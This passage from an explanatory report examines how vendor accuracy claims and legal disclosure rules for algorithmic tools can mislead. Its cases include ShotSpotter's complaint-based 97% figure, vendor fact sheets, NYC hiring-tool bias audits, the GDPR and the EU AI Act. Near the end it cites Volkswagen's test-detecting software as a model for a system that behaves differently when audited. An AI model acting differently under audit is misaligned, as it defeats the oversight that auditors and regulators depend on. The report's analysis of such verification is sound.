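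Explanations can also go out of date. Jev's versions 1.13 and 1.14 made the same decision on about 99% of requests, but the word or phrase with the largest estimated effect changed in 9 to 10% of them. The vendor's documentation also changed between 29 September and 20 October 2026, when TypeSafe released version 1.14 and added experimental image input to a tool it had described as text-only. An undated statement that "Jev accepts only text" would have become wrong during those weeks. Brom and Weigang therefore label every claim about a tool as vendor documentation, code, their own measurement or "not published", and record the date they read the documentation and the exact version of the code.

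## Accuracy figures supplied by sellers

Brom and Weigang could check Jev's confidence values because they knew the right answer to every request. Police departments that buy ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, rarely learn the right answer, since the noise is over by the time officers arrive. ShotSpotter's vendor, SoundThinking, advertises 97% accuracy. In New York, city auditors found that police had confirmed a shooting after only 8 to 20% of alerts. Both figures come from real records, and the main difference is how alerts were counted when nobody could tell what had happened.

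Microphones on lamp posts and utility poles pick up loud bangs. Software classifies each sound and works out where it came from, and an employee listens to the recording before deciding whether to alert the police. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds.

### How the company arrives at 97%

The figure comes from customer complaints. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), a review that the company commissioned, describes the procedure. When police think the system has made a mistake, they can report it. The company's staff then review the incident and rule on whether it was an error of one of four kinds:

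- an alert when there was no gunfire
- gunfire that the system detected but dismissed as something else
- gunfire that it did not detect at all
- gunfire that it placed more than 25 metres from the true location

Staff can also rule that the police were mistaken, or that the system was never meant to detect the shot, for example because someone fired it indoors.

The company sent out 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.69% for that period and found that customers had reported no gunfire after 0.36% of alerts. The company usually rounds these figures to 97% and a "false positive rate" of 0.5%. Here that term seems to mean the share of alerts that were wrong, which would imply a positive predictive value of 99.5%. Statisticians normally use it for the share of harmless sounds that set off an alert.

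If both percentages have roughly the same denominator, false alerts make up less than a sixth of the recorded errors. That share is oddly low for a system that has to tell gunshots from fireworks, but it makes sense because police report the errors. They may have a victim or shell casings to prove that the system missed a shooting. But when it mistakes a firework for a gun, officers find an empty street, as they often do after real gunfire, so they have nothing definite to report and the alert counts as correct.

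The count of missed gunfire is similarly incomplete. Edgeworth's review opens by stating that 88% of gunfire goes unreported to police. If so, the police would seldom know when ShotSpotter had missed a shot. The statistic comes from a 2016 Brookings Institution study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac. The study used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire, so any false alerts would have inflated the unreported share.

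### What the commissioned review checked

Edgeworth compared the company's error data with monthly scorecards that the company had sent to customers, found that the two agreed, and recalculated the percentages. This was indirect verification, in the terms used for assurance audits. The review does not mention any attempt to listen to recordings or compare alerts with police files.

Edgeworth recognised that the figure depends on customers reporting errors. To test this, it removed the customers who reported least, up to the bottom tenth, and the accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It also recalculated the figure as if these customers had reported as often as the customer at the tenth percentile and every extra report were a real error. This also changed the accuracy by less than one point.

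These tests only compare police departments with one another, so they would reveal a few careless departments among many diligent ones, but not underreporting by nearly all of them. The department at the tenth percentile also reports less than 90% of the others do, so raising the departments below it to its level is a mild correction.

A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose a vendor sends 1,000 alerts and its customers report 30 of them as wrong. The vendor states an accuracy of 97%. The real figure is

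real accuracy = 1 − reported errors / (alerts × share of errors reported).

| Share of errors that customers report | Real errors | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 97% |
| Half | 60 | 94% |
| One in four | 120 | 88% |
| One in ten | 300 | 70% |
| One in 20 | 600 | 40% |

The vendor would state 97% accuracy in every row. If its staff also rejected ten of the 30 reports, that figure would rise to 98% with no change to the system.

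Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make the same objection to ShotSpotter's figure, arguing that customer error reports cannot replace rigorous testing. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking denies that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable and that the company has never published results from validation tests. But on a web page titled *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?*, it answers with the 0.5% figure, which comes from the complaint records and not from a test.

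Testers could check a gunshot detection system directly by firing guns and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places in the area it covers, without telling the system's reviewers. They would then count the gunshots it missed and the fireworks it reported as gunshots. The test would be expensive and would cover only some weapons and streets, but the testers would know what each sound was.

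### What police found at the scene

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and in 4,556 cases the outcome indicated evidence of a gun crime. The inspector general reported this as 9.1%, the share of all alerts. The share of alerts with a recorded outcome is 10.9%. Matthews, Murray and Dean write that police found no evidence after the other 45,620 alerts, but that total includes 8,346 with no recorded outcome.

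New York's records are more useful because the police there separate alerts they couldn't confirm from alerts they judged to be wrong. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, released in June 2024, gives the figures for June 2023. Of 940 alerts, police confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example), and could not confirm the other 771. The share of correct alerts therefore depends almost entirely on how one counts the unconfirmed alerts.

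| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as gunfire | 893 / 940 | 95% |
| Leave them out | 122 / 169 | 72% |
| Count them as false alarms | 122 / 940 | 13% |

The company's method resembles the first row, and its critics usually quote the figure in the last row. Neither treatment is well supported. Even the 13% may be slightly too high, because the police count an emergency call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and callers can also mistake fireworks for gunshots.

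But the first row is also a problem for the company. If the police were right about the 47, at least 5% of that month's alerts were false, ten times the advertised rate. New York in June 2023 may have been unusual. If it was typical, customers must have reported only about one in 14 false alerts for Edgeworth to arrive at 0.36%.

### An alert without evidence

SoundThinking's main reply is that finding no evidence doesn't make an alert false. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* points out that officers may arrive late or have little time to search, that shooters sometimes pick up the casings, and that witnesses leave or won't talk. It adds that the same is true when a resident reports gunfire by phone.

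This is correct, and figures from Pittsburgh support it. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) compares alerts with emergency calls about gunfire. Police classed 25% of the alerts as unfounded and 24% of the calls, and wrote a report after 16% and 14%. So a low rate of evidence is partly a feature of gunfire reports in general, and anyone who quotes Chicago's 9.1% without a comparison of this kind makes ShotSpotter look worse than it may be. (The controller also rates 63% of alerts as "productive", but that category includes a clear indication that no report was needed.)

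SoundThinking lists the Pittsburgh report among its independent research. The company doesn't explain how a quarter of alerts can be unfounded in a system with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Pittsburgh police may call an alert "unfounded" whenever they find nothing, in which case the two figures would measure different things.

The company's reply that a lack of evidence at the scene doesn't prove an alert false also weakens its own figure. By the same reasoning, an alert isn't proven correct because the customer didn't report an error. SoundThinking tries to avoid this by arguing that an alert is "itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred", but that assumes the alert was right, which is the point in dispute. The recording is evidence, but someone other than the vendor would have to listen to it to check the alert.

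Better evidence of false alerts comes from the Fourth of July. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people accused of crimes, obtained New York police records of 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Around the holiday, the number of alerts rose by 200 to 250% and the confirmation rate dropped. Some people fire guns to celebrate, but fireworks probably caused most of the increase. The organisation also cites an analysis by the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, in which 16% of Boston's alerts corresponded to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and other ordinary noises. But it calls New York's unconfirmed alerts "largely false", and so makes the mistake SoundThinking complains about, which is to treat a lack of confirmation as proof that an alert was false.

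A system with many false alarms could still be worth buying. According to SoundThinking's own analysis, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than emergency calls did during the period the inspector general reviewed. In New York in June 2023, nobody had phoned about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Police spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings. A city could reasonably decide that this is a good use of police time, but to decide it needs both the number of shootings nobody phoned about and the hours spent on unconfirmed alerts, and the 97% figure includes neither.

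### A contract that ignores false alarms

New York's contract sets a target of 90%. SoundThinking's reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024), describes this as an obligation to "maintain a 90% accuracy rate". The comptroller's auditors printed the formula:

performance rate = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The score counts false alarms as "alerts sent" rather than as errors, so they raise it. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a rate of 105 / 135, or 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts about slamming doors, the rate would have been 270 / 300, or 90%. No evidence suggests that the company did anything like this, but the contract gives the vendor no reason to prevent false alarms, even if the deployer wants fewer wasted trips.

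The formula resembles sensitivity, the share of real shootings that the system catches. It would equal sensitivity only if every alert were real and the police learned of every shooting the system missed. The penalty is also modest, since the city gets a credit worth only two weeks of a borough's fees if the rate there falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter.

The police department told the auditors that confirmed shootings are a poor measure, since later investigation may confirm an alert that officers could not confirm at the scene. The auditors replied that the department doesn't record these later confirmations, so nobody can tell how many there are. The department also said it was open to a better standard but that nobody had proposed one. That was a fair objection, because the auditors recommended "more meaningful performance standards" without giving a formula. One option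 is to have independent listeners judge a random sample of recordings each month, including sounds that the company dismissed.

In February 2025 the New York City Comptroller refused to register the renewal of the ShotSpotter contract. The reason was procedural and unrelated to the audit, according to the office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025).

### The people who listen

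The 97% also reflects the judgment of employees who review the software's decisions, though it is easy to misread as the accuracy of an algorithm alone. The Associated Press obtained a confidential 19-page company document on how this review works. Employees can overrule the software, and the company said in 2021 that they disagreed with it about 10% of the time. According to the document, they should consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they are completely certain.

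The company acknowledges that these reviewers exist, and Edgeworth's review describes their work. But the company fought for more than a year in a Chicago court to keep secret how they decide. In the terms of the rental leaflet, the stated mechanism included the human reviewers but left out their decision rule.

In the court case, prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murdering a man inside his car. The software had classified the noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed it to a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. Since a man had been shot, the reviewer may well have been right about the noise. But the software's 98% confidence and the reviewer's opinion can't both be reliable here, and the company's accuracy figure doesn't show which to trust.

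SoundThinking says, based on millions of incidents, that human review adds accuracy and consistency. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who studies voice recognition, told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether the software would do better with a reviewer or alone, and that the company should run a validation study to find out. Such a study would need sounds of known origin, scored once by the software alone and once by the software with a reviewer. Counting disagreements between the software and reviewers can't settle the question, because either could be wrong.

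In *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, Max (2023) argues that courts should not admit ShotSpotter evidence until tests of this sort have established its error rates. Max heads the forensic science division of the Cook County Public Defender, so he has a professional interest in keeping it out. His argument is still strong for criminal trials. A false alert that sends a patrol car to an empty street wastes half an hour, but a jury may treat the same alert as proof that someone fired a gun.

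Chicago may soon have a chance to collect better data. It stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, and in a referendum on 3 November 2026 nearly 72% of voters urged the mayor to replace it. *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that the city had planned to try one firm's technology but now intends to test several. If the firms' microphones covered the same streets, the city could investigate every bang that one system reported and another did not, without waiting for complaints. There may be little time for this, because the council voted on 18 November to give the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

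### Fact sheets without figures

ShotSpotter supplies an accuracy figure with a published account of how the company counts errors. Many vendors give local governments much less information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies a form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors of AI systems to fill in. The form has 23 open-ended questions about what a system does, what data its makers trained it on, how they tested it and how well it performs.

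The researchers collected 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Two of the researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on several topics, using a scheme from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

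The answers about performance were no better:

- 21 of the 39 sheets gave no performance results.
- 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number.
- None of the evaluations that vendors did report used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not repeat them or compare two products on the same cases.

Even the sheets with numbers were often hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another claimed a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time. The second figure doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate, though it may matter a great deal to a busy office.

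Vendors gave several reasons for withholding information. They assume that anything they send to a government may become public under freedom of information laws. One said that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands", and another described the company's methods as its edge. Many also build their products on another company's language model and don't know what data went into it. Since the coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable list, vendors treat them as advertising. Some buyers encourage this. One city finance specialist reported caring only about how a product solved the problem, not how it was programmed.

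These reasons better explain why vendors don't describe their training data and methods than why they don't report results. A vendor can report that its tool was right in 870 of 1,000 cases without revealing how it works. It can also test a product built on someone else's model, as outside researchers do with hiring tools. Some results are more likely missing because the vendor never ran a proper test, or ran one and disliked the result, but the study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

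Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form is still useful for starting a conversation. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor who answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the completed forms alone, and governments to add independent audits, trials or tests of their own.

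This is sensible advice for an agency with staff who know what to ask. The researchers found that many agencies lack such staff, and an expert seller may give an inexperienced buyer only more advertising. The study covers vendors who chose to fill in the form, and the researchers worked alongside the coalition as volunteers. The missing results are still striking, since vendors who volunteer for a transparency scheme are probably more open than average.

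### When a regulator checks the number

Vendors who advertise a false accuracy figure can face legal action, even where no law requires them to publish one. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, a company that sold a program for estimating whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Workado advertised the program as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general writing. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. The FTC said the developers had trained the model to classify academic writing, while Workado told customers that the training also covered material such as blog posts.

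The order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the accuracy of such products without reliable evidence. A few months before the Workado settlement, the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which said it had trained its face recognition software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and software-generated variants of those pictures.

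In December 2025 the FTC narrowed its approach to AI in one respect when it set aside an order against the writing assistant Rytr, which it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. That case was about how people might misuse a product, so the rule against unsupported accuracy claims still applies.

Workado's claim was unusually easy to check. A tester can collect texts by known authors, generate others with a language model, and count the program's mistakes in an afternoon. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that ShotSpotter's 97% is wrong, because the company can point to complaint records that produce that number. Enforcement also comes after customers have bought the product and relied on it.

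### Reading a vendor's figure

A buyer who wants to know what an accuracy figure means for her own organisation needs to ask about six things.

- **Test data.** She needs to know which cases the vendor counted and whether they resemble hers. Workado's model may have done well on academic prose, which is no help to someone checking blog posts.
- **Labels.** Someone decided which answers were right. With ShotSpotter the police raise possible errors and the company rules on them. Epic's first sepsis model looked better when hospital bills decided who had been ill.
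- **Exclusions.** ShotSpotter's figure leaves out shots fired indoors, outside the covered area or from small-calibre weapons. Edgeworth's review gives the limit as "less than 25mm", which would exclude almost every gun a person can carry. New York's contract has .25 calibre, about 6 mm, and that is presumably what Edgeworth meant.
- **Threshold.** The vendor should give the cut-off behind the figure, and the buyer should use the same one. ShotSpotter's final cut-off is a reviewer's sense of certainty, which may vary from one employee to the next.
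- **Base rate.** The same system can do well in one week and badly in another.
- **Version and date.** The figure applies to the software and staff of the period in which someone measured it.

The base rate can change even within one city. Suppose a system sends alerts for 95% of gunshots and 5% of other bangs. In an ordinary week with 100 gunshots and 900 other bangs, 68% of its alerts are real. In the week of the Fourth of July, with 100 gunshots and 9,000 other bangs, only 17% are real, and a yearly average would not show this drop.

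Missing dates can be just as misleading. SoundThinking's web pages give the false positive rate as 0.5% "in the last four years", without naming the years. They are probably 2019 to 2022, the period in the title of Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*. A city official reading this in December 2026 would naturally think the rate covered 2023 to 2026.

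## What the law makes deployers show

The Federal Trade Commission acts against false accuracy figures once a product is on sale, but other laws require deployers or vendors to provide information before they use or sell a tool, or when someone asks. Some of these laws require a figure, and others require a description of how the tool works. Far fewer require evidence that the description is true.

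| Law | Figure | Description | Who checks whether the description is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring and promotion | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race | Which characteristics the tool assesses | No routine check |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on automated decisions | None | How the tool used this person's data | A data protection authority or a court, usually after a complaint |
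| The EU's AI Act, on "high-risk" systems | Accuracy, stated in the instructions | Technical documentation, and an explanation for people affected | Usually the developer, with later checks by public authorities |

### New York City's impact ratios

Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that has a decisive or leading part in screening job applicants or choosing staff for promotion. An independent auditor must have carried out a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The main result is the impact ratio:

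selection rate = applicants from a group whom the tool selects / all applicants from that group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Federal agencies generally follow the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage.

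The city sets no minimum result for the audit. Employers don't have to take any specific action whatever it finds, although other discrimination laws still apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. In an example from the Rules of the City of New York, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 64.2% of Hispanic applicants score above the median, compared with 37.5% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that result and fully meet the audit requirement.

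The employer would not have to show that "culture fit" is related to the job. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group, though it would be useless for hiring. One commenter told New York City during the rule-making that a bias audit must also consider whether the scores are valid, and that ratios alone would give misleading results. The final rules still require only the rates and ratios.

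The audit also doesn't have to examine how the tool works. Employers must tell applicants which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that applicants can also ask in writing for the type and source of the data. In the rental leaflet's terms, these disclosures cover part of the target and part of the inputs but not the rule, and the auditor doesn't have to test any of them.

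### What employers published

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer largely decides whether its tool is covered. Two companies can use the same software and give it different weight, so only one needs an audit. A missing report may mean that the company has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover its tool, or has an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't confirm that it didn't.

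The same discretion makes the published audits a poor sample. An employer with a bad ratio has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since publishing the ratio could invite a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum penalty for ignoring the law is $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. One of those auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so ratios calculated from them don't describe the hiring tool.

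Real records have gaps as well. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those people out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the range of selection rates that a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

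Suppose 20 more people in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 / 120 (33%) to 60 / 120 (50%). With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio would lie between 0.67 and 1, so it could be well above or below the published 0.8. Where audits gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

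### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's first two years of enforcing New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, released in December 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, where applicants are supposed to complain, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

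The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would go further than checking a published table, though a vendor can make almost any tool look good by choosing which cases to show.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, but also prices and subscriptions, so it may not address hiring tools right away.

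### Passing overall and failing job by job

Even perfect enforcement would leave a fault in the calculation. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers and from different kinds of job. An invented example shows what pooling can hide:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
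| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking in real decisions. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants by how they play online games, and covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

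Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, which compares Black applicants with White applicants, is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

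| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes the first share in the middle row as "26% of Black applicants", but it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.

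The vendor said it worked to remove bias from every model before release, and a study it paid for found that the seven models examined were trained with constraints against adverse impact. The models may well have been trained that way, but the constraints didn't guarantee that a model would avoid adverse impact for a given job, because the applicants could differ from the people in the training data.

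Headlines about the study tend to omit its limits. The records end before the city began enforcing Local Law 144, so they show that a tool could pass the pooled calculation, but not that this one passed an audit under the law. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Adverse impact isn't always illegal, because an employer may be able to show that a selection method serves a real business need. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they can't say whether the software was picking the right people. New York's audits also leave out job performance.

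An audit of one tool at one employer would also miss whether the same applicants fail everywhere, which could happen even if each employer's ratios were acceptable. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than independent decisions would produce.

### The EU's right to an explanation

European law focuses on the individual rather than the group. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what that phrase requires.

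A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating. After years of litigation, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know. It asked, among other things, whether information counts as meaningful only if she can use it to check that the explanation is accurate.

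The Court ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

The word "actually" matters for an audit because it means the explanation must be faithful to how the tool made the decision, so a general leaflet about credit scoring isn't enough. An auditor can also test a claim about how different data would have changed the result. If the company says an applicant would have passed with an extra €300 a month in income, the auditor can check by changing only her income and running the tool again.

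But she can't run that test herself, and the company may object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a country can't adopt a general rule that trade secrets defeat such requests. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much she may see. She is better off than Eric Loomis, who never learned how COMPAS weighed the factors in his score. But a judge who receives the formula still needs an auditor who can test it, and the ruling doesn't provide one.

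The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The right may not apply if a deployer's staff really do weigh other evidence.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act covers many tools that leave the last word to a person. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits and several kinds of police work. The "provider", usually the vendor, has most of the duties:

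- Accuracy: the system must reach an "appropriate" level for its purpose, and the instructions must state that level and the measures used. The Act sets no minimum percentage.
- Documentation: a technical file must describe the system's logic, what its makers designed it to optimise, the training data, and the tests, with signed and dated reports.
- Records: the system must automatically log events while it runs, so that someone can later trace what happened.
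- Explanation: a person whom a decision significantly affects can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The documentation duty would have helped with several of the cases in medicine and criminal justice. It would have required documenting that the care-management score optimised for cost, and describing the real age curve in COMPAS as well as the straight line in the manual.

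The Act's weak point is that providers of hiring, credit and welfare tools assess their own systems and declare that they comply. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems, as well as many products that already needed outside approval under safety law. National authorities can later demand the documentation and the training and test data. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The Act therefore gives public auditors enough access to prove a provider's description of its tool false, but it doesn't require anyone to try to do so before the tool goes on sale.

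Providers also have some of the discretion that weakened New York's law. A provider may conclude that a tool with a listed use is not high-risk if the tool only does something minor, such as a narrow preparatory task. The provider has to document that conclusion, and it can't use the exception for a tool that profiles people, as most risk scores do.

The main duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them. They will now start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, and on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and credit. Until then, people in the EU who are rejected by a hiring tool have to rely mostly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

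### Medicare's review of treatment requests

A government that buys a tool can demand evidence in the contract, without waiting for a general law. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had that opportunity when it introduced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Since January 2026, companies in six states have used AI to help with prior authorisation, which means reviewing requests for certain treatments, such as nerve stimulators and some knee operations, before Medicare agrees to pay.

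The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, says the programme protects patients from unnecessary procedures and taxpayers from waste. It says the coverage rules have not changed and licensed clinicians, not machines, make every final decision to refuse a request. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse requests, although the agency says it adjusts the payments for the quality of their work.

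The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records about the programme. It announced the release of more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). The pages include requests for information, which agencies commonly use to put written questions to companies. According to EFF, records it had published earlier showed delayed and refused care, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. EFF campaigns for tighter limits on automated decisions, and reports of harm don't show how often the reviews go wrong. Even so, the public should have been able to see such records without a lawsuit.

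A vendor's written answer still gives only a figure or a description. The agency's central claim that clinicians decide is as vague as the rental leaflet's line about a trained agent. An auditor could ask how long clinicians spend on each case the software marks for refusal, and how often they disagree with it. If they spent 30 seconds per file and agreed 99.9% of the time, the claim would be technically true but nearly meaningless.

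Many patients and doctors never appeal, so successful appeals would be a poor measure of error, just as customer complaints are a poor measure of ShotSpotter's false alerts. Independent clinicians could instead review a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the software's recommendations.

### The dispute over auditor access

All these rules depend on what an auditor can see. Wright and colleagues note that in New York neither the employer nor the auditor it hires usually has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. Without that access, an auditor can still calculate impact ratios, which need only outcomes and demographic records, but can't test a description of how the system works.

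Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than the right to submit cases. They want auditors to have two further kinds of access. The first is to the model's internals, so that auditors can trace what drives an output, search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. The second is to information about the model and its development, including the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Auditors who read those results can begin with the faults the developer already knows about.

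Developers object to these audits for three reasons. First, anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying, and a copy on an auditor's computer is one more that could be stolen. Second, detailed knowledge of a tool can help people cheat it. Third, audits take up expensive staff time, which small vendors are less able to afford.

Theft is a much greater concern for advanced AI models, which cost a great deal to train, than for a formula with five inputs. Cheating is a real problem for a fraud score, but hardly for a score based on age and criminal record, which nobody can change. Both concerns are mostly reasons for controlling an auditor's access, not for refusing it. Courts that ordered reviews of DNA software used protective orders to keep it secret.

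Supervised access is the most practical compromise. The auditor works on the vendor's premises or on a computer that the vendor controls, runs her own tests on the full model and data, and takes away only the results. Alternatively, the vendor can provide an online service that returns internal measurements, such as the slope of the output with respect to each input, but not the weights. Either arrangement works only if the auditor chooses the tests and the vendor can't veto the findings. A read-only screen, like the one first offered to defence experts in the TrueAllele cases, isn't enough because the auditor can't run anything on it.

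Bommasani and colleagues worked on similar terms. They signed non-disclosure agreements about company information, but pymetrics had no right to edit, restrict or block the research. The arrangement was voluntary, and they worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU does for very large online platforms.

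### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor with full access may still examine a model other than the one in use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. New York's DNA laboratory also ran a different program from the one it had validated, though it had no plan to deceive.

Cryptography offers a way to tie the audit to later decisions without publishing the model:

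1. The vendor runs the model's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string. The vendor publishes the string.
2. The auditor confirms that the file she is testing produces the same string.
3. With each later decision, the vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematical evidence that a model matching the string produced this output from this input, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.
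4. A regulator, or the person affected, checks the proof with public software.

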